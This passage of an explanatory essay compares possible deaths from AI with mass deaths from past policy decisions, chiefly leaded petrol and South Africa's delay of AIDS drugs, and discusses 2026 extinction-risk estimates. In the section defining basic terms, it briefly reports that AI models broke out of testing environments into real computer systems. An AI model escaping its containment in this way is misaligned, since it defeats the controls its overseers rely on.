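# Comparing the risks of AI deployment with mass deaths caused by past policy decisions

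## What is being compared, and why people compare it

People who argue about artificial intelligence often compare the harm it might do with past decisions that led to many deaths, such as allowing lead in petrol, closing an aid agency or reacting late to an epidemic. Some make the comparison to warn about AI and others to calm fears, often using the same history. Researchers can use records to estimate how many people died because of past decisions, but they can only forecast deaths from AI, which may never happen.

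### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI, and he accused both of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", AI that exceeds human ability and improves itself. Prospect, a British magazine, quoted his comparison: "No other human activity poses this level of danger." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

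A day later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. His personal estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans was ">10% within the next decade" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), and he added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable" on British television.

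Other specialists thought the fear was misplaced. *AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times report by Broad and Metz from the same week, quoted Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He imagined an AI and a virus each escaping from a laboratory and killing millions, and found the choice between them easy: "The worry is the virus."

These men are talking about different quantities. Coxon's "level of danger" has no unit. Hubinger gave the probability that everyone would die within a fixed period, and Etzioni compared how likely each event was to kill millions. Someone could consistently believe that a virus is more likely than AI to kill millions and that AI is more likely than anything else to kill everyone. The real disagreement is about how close we are to AI systems able to do such things. Etzioni also said that "we are very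 far away" from them, whereas Hubinger's ten-year figure makes sense only if they are fairly near.

The exchange reached politicians within days. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. When reporters asked President Trump whether he had concerns about extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any" (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). He was concerned instead about losing the lead over China.

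People had compared AI with pandemics before. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement signed by Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as other dangers of that class. They gave no probability or death toll. The headline of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went beyond this claim about priority and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size that is not in the signed statement.

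### The basic terms

*AI deployment risk* is the chance and size of the harm from putting AI systems into use, through accident, misuse or loss of control. One example is the chance that an untrained person makes a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help, and the number of people the virus would kill. Use inside a company counts too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke out of testing environments and into real computer systems, and no customer was involved.

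Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a common formula, R = H × E × V, in which risk is the probability of a hazard times the value of what is exposed to it times how vulnerable the exposed thing is. He complains that people in the September debate treat "AI" as the hazard, when the hazard should be a definite event. The complaint seems fair, though it doesn't rule out estimating the risk. A life insurer can estimate a customer's chance of dying without naming the cause, because it has records of a great many deaths. Nobody has a comparable record for AI.

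A *policy decision* is a choice by a government or regulator to act, permit, forbid or delay, including a choice to do nothing. For example, Britain removed its speed limit for cars in 1931. According to Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026), cars killed more than 7,000 people in 1934, about 70 per cent of them pedestrians and cyclists. The following year Britain set a 30 mph limit in built-up areas, the police enforced it, and road deaths fell by more than a tenth within a year.

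The *counterfactual* is what would have happened under a different decision, such as Britain enforcing a 30 mph limit from 1931 onwards. *Attributable deaths* are the deaths that occurred minus those that would have occurred under the counterfactual. If an enforced limit would have cut road deaths in 1934 by a tenth, about 700 of that year's deaths are attributable to the lack of one. But motorists had largely ignored the old 20 mph limit, so if the counterfactual is keeping that limit without enforcing it, the number attributable to the 1931 decision falls towards zero, although the same people died.

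The same difficulty affects the debate over USAID, the American foreign-aid agency that the Trump administration began to dismantle in January 2025. Elon Musk, who helped dismantle it, puts the deaths at "zero point zero". A paper in the Lancet projected 14 million by 2030. A Hindustan Times article, *How many people are dying as a result of USAID's demise?*, rejects both figures, partly because the largest estimates assume that everything the agency funded ended, when other government bodies took over much of it. *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (Kenny and Sandefur, 2025) estimates 500,000 to 1,000,000 lives lost, based on the fall in money actually spent.

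*Expected deaths* are the deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, then summed. If we treat Hubinger's figure as exactly 10 per cent, and assume that eight billion people are alive and that otherwise nobody dies, there are 800 million expected deaths, even though the only possible outcomes are that all eight billion die or nobody does. Expected deaths are therefore an average over possible futures, whereas attributable deaths come from comparing the actual past with a hypothetical one.

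### Why decisions make a different comparison from disasters

A past policy decision offers more to learn from than a natural disaster, because somebody could have chosen otherwise. One can ask what the people in charge knew at the time, which options they rejected and who pressed them to wait, and then put the same questions to the people now deciding about AI. The death toll of a natural disaster can still give a sense of scale. An asteroid could kill more people than any policy has, but nobody decides whether it hits. Broad and Metz report that NASA puts the risk this century of an impact that would endanger human existence at essentially zero. Coxon's own comparison was with other human *activities*, which excludes asteroids.

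Deaths from natural hazards are hard to separate from deaths caused by policy decisions. A virus is natural, but the one in Etzioni's example escapes from a laboratory, and governments write laboratory safety rules. In an epidemic such as Covid-19, some people would have died under any policy, so only the remaining deaths can be attributed to the policy decision.

People also dispute whether stopping help counts as killing. The Bulwark's *Yes, the Cuts to USAID Have Killed* argues that it does when someone abruptly withdraws food or medicine from a child who has no other way to get it. Researchers can count attributable deaths without settling this, since the subtraction works whether or not anyone is to blame. But blame affects the force of the comparison, because someone who tells a regulator that he is repeating a deadly mistake is accusing him as well as making a forecast.

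For AI it is less obvious who could choose otherwise. Stanciuc describes a trap in which researchers see the danger but carry on because they believe that if they stop, a less careful competitor will take the lead. If they are right, someone else would still build superintelligence if one company stopped, so that company's choice may affect few lives. A government can bind every company in its territory, and several governments together could do more. Past policy decisions therefore resemble the choices governments face more than those a single company faces.

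### Likeness and size

"Comparison" can mean two things, which need different evidence. One is *analogy*, which means using a past case whose outcome is known (the source case) to infer how a new one (the target case) will go. The other is *comparison of size*, which means judging which of two harms is larger.

Marc Andreessen, an investor and Meta board member, has compared resistance to AI with Britain's nineteenth-century "red flag" laws, which required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. The analogy implies that fear of a new machine is again holding back something useful. A Crooked Timber post disputes this history. Parliament was concerned with steam traction engines, which might scare horses. It dropped the flag requirement in 1878, some years before Karl Benz built the first petrol car, and when it repealed the last of the laws in 1896, England had at most a few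 dozen cars. On this account, the laws hardly delayed the car. The post instead compares AI deployment with Britain's abolition of the speed limit in 1931 and the deaths that followed.

Neither analogy depends much on how many people died on British roads. To refute one, a critic has to find a difference between cars and AI that invalidates the inference. A comparison of size, by contrast, needs accurate numbers in the same unit, but the two things don't have to be similar. For example, one can ask whether an asteroid or a famine would kill more people without assuming that famines behave like asteroids.

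Writers slide from one operation to the other quite easily. In The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), the columnist asks whether it is unreasonable to compare AI with nuclear weapons and answers that it is not, because AI "might also bring great harms". The article appeared under a line recommending a technological disarmament pact between the United States and China. Equal harm would be a reason to take both dangers equally seriously. It would not show that a remedy designed for warheads suits software, which anyone can copy. (The columnist does expect the attempt at regulation to fail, in all probability.)

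People can also move from saying that two cases are alike to assuming that their harms are similar in size, and this is harder to notice. Anyone who uses the motor car as a model for AI also assumes harm on the car's scale, thousands of deaths a year, and a chance to correct mistakes. Britain dropped its speed limit in 1931, saw the result and had a new one by 1935. Hubinger claims that AI might leave nobody alive to make the correction. The history of motoring cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about whether the harm from AI would be recoverable.

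### To warn, to reassure and to rank

People who make the comparison as a warning usually pick a case in which the harm grew while officials waited. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) points out that black lung, a disease of coal miners, had been identified by the mid-nineteenth century, but its cause, coal dust, came under American federal oversight only in 1969. Federal workplace standards for asbestos and lead came only after 1970. These cases show that regulators can be very late, but not how often a feared technology goes on to do great harm, since the column leaves out the fears that came to nothing.

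Andreessen's red flag comparison is meant to reassure. A milder kind of reassurance is to explain why people are afraid. James Hammitt, the director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people "tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones", and gave the example of airlines, which seem more dangerous than cars but are not. This explains well why AI would frighten people whatever its true risk, but it is weak evidence that the risk is small. Crash statistics show that the fear of flying is out of proportion, but there are no statistics for the catastrophes Coxon has in mind.

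Others rank the dangers to decide which deserves attention and money first, and the order depends heavily on what they rank by. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) covers a Lancet study in which both dangers count as unlikely but stand out for the scale of the harm. Etzioni ranked by likelihood. Even two probabilities may not be comparable. In a 2020 book, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic at one in 30 over a hundred years. Hubinger's figure for AI is more than three times as high over only ten years, but Ord's category also includes disasters that leave survivors with no prospect of recovery, and the two numbers are different people's judgements.

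Some critics object to ranking AI extinction at all. Prospect quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as writing that regulations designed around "a future fantasy" distract from the companies that hold power now. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had asked in the 2023 press release for work on immediate and future risks together. Stilgoe's objection holds only if attention to future risks reduces attention to present ones. That is plausible for a legislature with a full timetable, but neither man offers evidence on whether it does.

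### How comparisons enter policy

The fullest catalogue of such comparisons is a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Maas, in *AI is Like…*, lists 55 analogies that experts, officials and the public have used for AI, and notes what each brings to a policymaker's attention. Several bear on mass harm:

| AI as… | What the analogy brings forward |
|---|---|
| an ordinary IT product | product safety rules, procurement |
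| a weapon | the laws of war, proliferation, terror attacks |
| a strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | races between states, global proliferation |
| an enabling technology, like electricity | use across all industries, who gains and who loses |
| a source of unanticipated risks | rare catastrophes that markets are unlikely to prevent |

Each choice of analogy also leaves something out. Maas notes that treating AI as a product misses risks that arise during development, which is when the break-ins of summer 2026 happened. In court, the choice of analogy can determine who is liable. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives the example of a 1996 American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker is probably immune if judges liken the chatbot to a search engine, but may be liable if they liken it to an author of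 content.

A 2011 experiment cited by Maas suggests that such framings can shift opinion without reversing it. Participants read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read "beast" leaned towards law-and-order measures, while those who read "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures. A majority in both groups still favoured law and order, though it was smaller in the "virus" group. For AI, Maas offers cases but no measurements of the effect.

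A past case can also supply the design for an institution. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear firms set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each firm inspect the others' plants. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), whose author sits on the institute's advisory board, argues that AI companies should build something similar. But it notes that industries police themselves partly because they expect the government to step in if they do not, and the author doubts that Washington can still make that threat credible.

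Maas suggests asking which features any analogy highlights, which it hides and what other analogy could have been used. Nearly every analogy in the catalogue likens AI to a thing, such as a weapon or a brain, whereas a comparison with a past policy decision likens one choice to another. Someone who brings up leaded petrol is usually claiming that the people who now permit AI resemble the officials who permitted lead in what they know, who advises them and what they could still do instead.

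## How an argument from a past case to AI works: leaded petrol

An argument from leaded petrol to AI has the same form as any other argument by analogy:

1. The source case has features A, B and C.
2. The source case had outcome D.
3. The target case also has features A, B and C.
4. So the target case will probably have outcome D too.

In the leaded petrol case, D might stand for a long delay before governments acted or for millions of deaths, and the argument can work for one but not the other.

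### What makes an analogy a good one

The conclusion never follows with certainty, because two cases can share A, B and C and still differ in D. Finding more similarities doesn't necessarily help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but Reid had no reason to think that having a moon, for example, helps to produce life.

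The philosopher Mary Hesse dealt with this problem in 1966 by requiring that the shared features cause the outcome in the source case, and that no essential part of that cause be known to be missing from the target. In 2010 the philosopher Paul Bartha relaxed the first requirement, asking only for a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome, causal or not. Benjamin Franklin, for example, listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the electricity in his laboratory. He correctly inferred that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, although he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this attraction.

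Bartha's other requirement is that there be no *critical disanalogy*, meaning a known difference that would break the connection. British case law has an example. In 1932 the House of Lords held a drinks manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. Judges later applied the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. A lift is more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer, but judges did not apply the principle to a defective crane that injured a workman, because he could examine the crane and knew about the defect.

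John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general scheme can sort good analogies from bad ones. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) summarises his view that each inference is justified by a particular fact about the cases in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that nobody has found an acceptable general rule, but objects that Norton's view would leave most analogies with no useful standard. The dispute makes little practical difference for leaded petrol, because on either view one has to find out what caused the delay and what caused the deaths.

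Analogies also differ in how much they are meant to prove. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, which he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it did. The analogy only had to justify running the tests. Someone who cites leaded petrol to argue that AI may be doing slow, hidden damage can likewise ask for studies. But a person who uses it to predict that AI will kill millions cannot wait for the decisive test, so the analogy has to provide much more of the evidence.

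### How leaded petrol won permission

In the early 1920s General Motors, then second to Ford in car sales, wanted to sell more powerful engines. Petrol tended to ignite too early in these engines, a fault called "knock". In December 1921 the company's researchers in Dayton, Ohio, found that a lead compound, tetraethyl lead, prevented knock, according to a history in The Conversation (2021). General Motors, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name.

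The fullest account here is *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter by Needleman and Gee in a European Environment Agency report on early warnings. Herbert Needleman is not a neutral historian, because he was the scientist who linked lead to lower intelligence in children in 1979, and the industry attacked him for it. But the account in The Conversation, by a historian of media and the environment, agrees with the chapter on the main events.

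Warnings about leaded petrol came before it was widely used. In 1922 a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect at street level on busy roads. The Surgeon General, the head of the service, asked General Motors whether it had considered public health. Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, replied that it had thought seriously about the question but had no experimental data. He was still confident that lead would be undetectable in the average street.

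General Motors then paid the government's Bureau of Mines to run tests on animals. Under the agreement, the bureau had to submit its drafts to Ethyl for approval and write "ethyl" instead of "lead", even in internal letters. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, refused to take part and called for an unbiased investigation. The bureau ended his long-standing contract soon afterwards.

In October 1924 workers at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and had to be restrained. Needleman and Gee count five deaths there and at least six at two other plants, while The Conversation gives six and eleven. New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau of Mines published a report that found no danger to the public. Several experts, including the Surgeon General, objected that the study had tested too few animals for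 too short a time.

The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington in May 1925. The companies blamed the deaths on careless workers and argued that drivers and pedestrians would be exposed to far less lead than factory workers were. The public health side wanted the companies to prove their product safe before selling it. Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before anybody noticed.

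Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, replied that 27 months of public use had produced no known poisonings. Few people knew that he was a paid consultant to Ethyl. A week earlier, he had privately told the Public Health Service that he agreed with a colleague who wanted to stop the public from using lead, but that he feared "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".

The meeting lasted less than seven hours. The Surgeon General had planned two or three days for it, including a discussion of other additives, but the Public Health Service cancelled the second day under pressure from the car and oil industries, according to The Conversation. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated.

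The committee had seven months and studied 252 garage attendants, chauffeurs and factory workers. In 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that the government regulated how the fuel was distributed and used. It added that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The final report left out one member's recommendation to keep looking for alternatives.

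### Why the permission lasted

The Public Health Service never carried out the long-term studies that the committee had asked for, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all research on tetraethyl lead. The service recommended a maximum dose per gallon, which Ethyl accepted at once. This relieved the government of pressure to write the regulations that the committee had made a condition of its approval.

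The main authority on lead in those decades was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl had financed. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same factory, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead occurs naturally in the body and does no harm at such levels. Critics pointed out that the second group had been breathing the fumes too. Kehoe accepted this and tested people in a remote Mexican farming village instead. He found lead in the villagers, their food and their utensils, and took this as confirmation that lead in the body is natural.

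In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth, showed that Kehoe had mistaken the typical lead levels in his villagers for natural ones. To date rocks, Patterson had needed to keep stray lead out of his samples, and he realised how much of it came from human activity. He and his colleagues estimated that modern people carry about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors did. After Patterson refused research money from Ethyl, the Public Health Service did not renew his contract and the American Petroleum Institute terminated another.

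Health evidence and the arrival of catalytic converters both helped end the use of leaded petrol. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit the converters, which lead ruins, to meet new air pollution rules. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction in lead in 1973, also citing health, and Ethyl and DuPont sued. They won at first but lost on appeal in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. The United States did not ban sales completely until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in August 2021, almost a century after the discovery in Dayton.

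The common claim that a harmless alternative existed all along is largely true. Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on a blend of petrol and alcohol, and about two dozen other industrial countries were using such blends by 1925. After his company invested in lead, he and his superior publicly denied that any alternative existed. But he had also calculated that alcohol made from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, so giving up lead might have made driving more expensive.

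### How many people lead kills

Bjorn Larsen, an economist, and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana of the World Bank produced the highest of the well-known estimates, attributing about 5.5 million deaths from cardiovascular disease in 2019 to lead. Healio's *Global lead exposure greater CVD risk factor than smoking, cholesterol* (2023) reports that their 95 per cent interval was roughly 2.3 to 8.3 million and that more than nine in ten of the deaths were in low- and middle-income countries.

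For the same year, the Global Burden of Disease study, a large project run from the University of Washington, estimated 850,000 deaths, with an interval of 520,000 to 1.21 million (*Chronic lead exposure and burden of cardiovascular disease during 1990–2019*). The two intervals don't overlap. The main reason for the difference, as the radio station WYSO (2023) explained, is that the lower figure includes only deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana think raised blood pressure is a small part of the damage.

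The University of Washington researchers have since moved much closer to them. *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the next edition of the study, which puts the toll for 2021 at about 1.48 million. The university's newest estimate is 3.5 million for 2023, according to Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally*. This estimate uses lead in bone, which reflects exposure over a lifetime, and counts damage to blood vessels as well as high blood pressure. The toll cannot have quadrupled in four years, so most of the increase must come from changes in method.

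*Lead Poisoning* (2024), a review in a leading medical journal, states the estimate of 5.5 million deaths as fact but adds no new evidence for it. The original paper, the World Bank's *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults*, is more careful. Its abstract says that blood lead measurements need much improvement, especially in poorer countries, where most of the estimated deaths occur.

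Another worry is that lead may merely accompany poverty and other things that cause these deaths. The Center for Global Development's *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?* looked for studies in which exposure was close to random, and found only two on adult deaths. One compared people by their exposure to car-racing tracks that used leaded fuel. The post scaled up that study's result to the average blood lead of poorer countries and got a doubling of cardiovascular deaths, whereas Larsen and Sánchez-Triana had assumed a 50 per cent increase. It calls their figure "big, but not implausible". That seems fair, though the scaling multiplies the effect of a very small change in blood lead by fifty and assumes that harm rises linearly with blood lead.

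*The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension*, a position paper from the European Society of Hypertension, criticises an estimate that lead kills 412,000 Americans a year. Researchers had measured people's blood lead once, around 1990, and followed them for 19 years without allowing for the steep fall in lead over that time. A later analysis of nearly 35,000 Americans that allowed for this fall found no association between blood lead and total mortality. This weakens the American figure more than the global one, because average blood lead in poorer countries is several times higher than in the later American data.

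These totals cover lead from all sources, so none of them is a death toll for petrol. When Larsen's paper appeared, he told AFP (2023) that "we're still a little in the dark" about how much each source contributes. The same report describes tests on 5,000 consumer goods and foods from 25 developing countries, which found high rates of lead contamination in metal pots, ceramic dishes, paint, cosmetics and toys. The newest study also estimated exposure from all sources together. According to Air Quality News, past petrol use explains much of the long-term burden, but the researchers did not isolate its share.

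Even a modest share of the 3.5 million deaths could be terrible. If petrol caused a tenth of them, to pick a share purely for illustration, that would be 350,000 deaths a year. The deaths also continue long after the fuel has gone. *Trends in global burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows annual deaths from lead rising from 530,000 in 1990 to 900,000 in 2019, while most of the remaining countries were giving up leaded petrol. The world's population grew and aged over that period, and older people still carry lead from earlier decades in their bones. To estimate from any of these totals how many deaths the 1926 decision caused, one would also have to say what fuel people would have burned instead.

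### Applying the story to AI

In June 2026 Lauren Weinstein, who runs a mailing list on privacy, compared the way large technology companies deploy AI with the introduction of leaded petrol. In *AI and Gasoline*, Weinstein (2026) argues that companies chose lead for profit even though people knew its dangers and had alternatives. Weinstein says companies now push AI on people who don't need it and build polluting data centres to run it. The comparison rests on a shared "corporate mindset" of putting profits before people. It doesn't depend on a forecast of deaths from AI, and Weinstein doesn't make one.

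*Regulation Works*, a post about how governments regulated earlier industries, uses lead as an example of harm that is hard to trace. No single tank of petrol caused a measurable injury, and courts wanted proof of a direct cause. The post puts social media in the same category and adds that technology companies now manufacture doubt as lead and tobacco companies did. The comparison helps explain why a harm might go unpunished, but somebody still has to show that the harm exists, because a harmless product would also leave no traceable injuries. Needleman did this for lead by measuring the metal in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children.

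Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* compares AI with plastics rather than leaded petrol. Plastics began in the 1860s as a substitute for ivory in billiard balls, and production quadrupled during the Second World War. By the time scientists found debris in the Sargasso Sea in 1972, plastic was part of almost everything. American law on plastics is still a patchwork. The article argues that AI is spreading in the same way, into toothbrushes, toys and classrooms, while its makers are well aware of the possible consequences. It recommends rules graded by risk, as in the European Union's AI Act, and public education, which libraries could provide cheaply.

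Plastics resemble AI more than lead does in that both have a huge range of uses, whereas lead was a single additive that refiners could remove while cars kept running. But the history of plastics also raises a problem for the article's proposal to sort AI uses by risk in advance. The article notes that plastic in the stomachs of seabirds in the 1960s did not make it obvious that particles would turn up in human brains six decades later. If early signs are such a poor guide to later harm, regulators could easily put some AI uses in the wrong class.

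The author of Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) thinks that different AI systems call for different analogies. Leaded petrol fits a system that solves a narrow problem and does wider damage through carelessness, like the Amazon recruitment tool that learned to mark down women. An AI that escapes control and kills everyone is more like mustard gas, which the world outlawed within twelve years of a laboratory accident that revealed what it could do. People who choose leaded petrol as their source case have therefore already chosen, perhaps without noticing, a slow harm over a sudden one. (How to choose among possible source cases is a problem of its own.)

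### What passes the test

The table compares leaded petrol with AI on the features that these writers mention or rely on.

| Feature | Leaded petrol | AI | Is AI alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' control of the evidence | Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research for 40 years | Companies test their own models, but some employees publish warnings | Partly |
| Spread before proof | In most American petrol by the mid-1930s, decades before independent studies | Already in phones, schools and toys, with long-term effects unknown | Yes |
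| Diffuse harm | Small doses to almost everyone | Possible for lost skills or mental illness, but not for a sudden catastrophe | For some harms |
| A known toxic mechanism | Doctors knew that lead is poisonous and accumulates in the body | No agreed account of how AI would kill on a large scale | No |
| Available substitutes | Alcohol blends, probably at a higher price | Depends on the use | Unclear |
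| Reversibility | Blood lead fell within years, but lead in bones and soil remains | A company can withdraw a service but not copies that others hold, and extinction would be final | Depends on the harm |

The prediction that AI will kill on a similar scale fails the test. The number of deaths from lead depends on what the metal does to the body and how much of it people absorb. The companies' control of research prolonged people's exposure, but it did not make lead poisonous. Suppose that tetraethyl lead had turned out to be harmless. Ethyl could have financed the same studies and the 1925 meeting could have ended just as early, and nobody would have died from breathing exhaust lead. So even a very close likeness between AI companies and Ethyl is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. (It may be some evidence, since a company that hides its data may have something to hide.)

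The missing mechanism is a critical disanalogy for the same prediction. In 1925 both sides knew that enough lead kills, because workers had just died of it, and they disagreed about whether street dust contained enough to do harm. Etzioni and Hubinger disagree about whether AI systems able to kill millions are close to being built, and no fact about petrol helps settle which of them is right.

Even if the analogy with lead fails to show that AI will kill millions, AI could still do so, and the number of deaths could be far lower or far higher than the toll of lead.

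The claim that early permission can outlast early evidence applies to AI much better. The permission of 1926 lasted because it rested on a short study and nobody outside the industry had both the duty and the money to continue the research. The companies also had an investment to protect, and critics had to prove harm before anyone would act. None of these causes is specific to lead, and any of them could recur with AI.

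AI companies' own researchers, such as Coxon and Hubinger, now warn the public, whereas Ethyl censored the word "lead". This difference doesn't undermine the comparison, because the public was warned about lead too. Newspapers put the dying workers on their front pages and senior professors from Yale and Harvard testified in Washington, but permission still followed within a year.

A better objection is that governments sometimes correct themselves quickly, as Britain did with its speed limit for cars. But a road death is immediately visible and has an obvious cause, while a heart attack caused by lead looks like any other. The lesson from petrol is therefore strongest for AI harms that are similarly hard to detect, such as a gradual loss of skills, which people might not notice for years and would then struggle to trace to a product. The petrol case shows that permission can stay in force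 after the evidence no longer supports it. A regulator could guard against that by attaching binding rules to the permission and paying for independent research, as the 1926 committee asked, and by continuing to look for substitutes, which one member wanted but the final report left out.

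## Counting the deaths caused by a past decision

Researchers have to estimate the deaths caused by a past decision, because they cannot observe how many people would have died had the decision been different. This is harder to estimate for leaded petrol than for cases in which a government withheld something that keeps people alive, as South Africa did when it delayed AIDS drugs from about 2000 to 2005 and the United States did when it closed USAID in 2025.

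In such cases the calculation has this form:

*attributable deaths = people who would die without help × (share who could have got help − share who got it) × chance that the help saves a life*

In principle, researchers can measure most of these terms, but not the share of people who could have got help, which depends on what one thinks the government was able to do.

### South Africa's delay of AIDS drugs

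Antiretroviral drugs stop HIV from multiplying and can keep people with AIDS alive for years. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa said that one of them, AZT, was toxic and that his government would not provide it. He later questioned whether HIV causes AIDS. His government restricted the use of donated nevirapine, which makes mothers less likely to pass HIV to their babies. It also obstructed a $72 million grant to the province of KwaZulu-Natal from the Global Fund, which pays for AIDS treatment in poorer countries. In 2005 about 320,000 South Africans died of AIDS, almost 900 a day.

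In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) estimated how many lives the government could have saved by starting a treatment programme in 2000. Because drug prices were falling fast and the Global Fund and PEPFAR, an American AIDS programme, were bringing in new money, they assumed that the programme could have treated 5 per cent of patients in 2000 and 50 per cent by the end of 2005. By then, Botswana was treating 85 per cent of its patients and Namibia 71 per cent.

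Next they subtracted the share of people South Africa actually treated and multiplied the difference by the number of AIDS deaths in the same year, which they took from UNAIDS, the United Nations' AIDS programme.

| Year | AIDS deaths | Could have had treatment | Had treatment | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | 5% | under 3% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | 10% | under 3% | 18,900 |
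| 2002 | 290,000 | 20% | under 3% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 30% | 3% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | 40% | under 10% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 50% | 23% | 86,400 |
| Total | | | | 334,300 |

In 2004, for example, the gap was 30 percentage points, and 30 per cent of 320,000 is 96,000. More than half of the total comes from the last two years, when the assumed programme would have been large.

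Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that treatment adds an average of 6.7 years to a patient's life, so the 334,300 lives lost amount to about 2.2 million years of life. If treatment added ten years instead, the loss would be 3.3 million years, but the number of lives lost would stay the same. A "life lost" here therefore means a person who died several years too early.

The number of lives also depends on counting everyone who would have received the drugs as saved, although African patients had raised mortality when they started treatment. If, as an illustration, one in five had died within the period anyway, the total would be about 267,000.

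The figure of 334,300 lives also leaves out babies infected by their mothers. In a separate calculation, the team estimated that a nevirapine programme would have prevented about 35,000 mother-to-child infections. They counted 45 lost years for each infected baby, or 1.6 million years in all, which is more than two-fifths of the total 3.8 million years lost.

The estimate of lost years of life depends most on who is counted. The main estimate covers only people who died. When Chigwedere and colleagues counted everyone with HIV whom the government could have treated, including people still alive, they got more than 1 million people and 7.9 million lost years of life. The estimated number of deaths depends most on what treatment coverage is assumed to have been feasible. Assuming a peak of 40 per cent instead of 50 lowers the number by about a third, to 226,800, while assuming Namibia's 70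 per cent raises it by half, to 503,300. The total number of AIDS deaths is also uncertain, and using UNAIDS' lower figures reduces the estimate to 240,000. No choice within these ranges brings the estimate near zero. To reach that result, one would have to argue that the government could not have treated more people than it did, or that the drugs did not work.

Cost was a real obstacle at first. *The Deadly Hand of Denial* (Geffen and Cameron, 2009) reports that a standard combination of drugs cost about $430 a month in 1998, nearly as much as most households earned. Nathan Geffen was the treasurer of the Treatment Action Campaign, which fought for access to the drugs, and Edwin Cameron was a judge living with HIV. Almost 40 pharmaceutical companies went to court to block a law that would have given the government more power to lower prices, and the United States threatened to put South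 Africa on a trade watch list. The companies withdrew in 2001, and the price eventually fell to less than a tenth of what it had been in 1998.

Chigwedere and colleagues allowed for this by starting their imagined programme at only 5 per cent coverage. Their estimate therefore excludes most people who died in the early years because the drugs were too expensive. An estimate that assumed the companies had also cut their prices in 1998 would be larger, and the companies would share responsibility for the deaths it counted.

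### Why a second estimate came out so close

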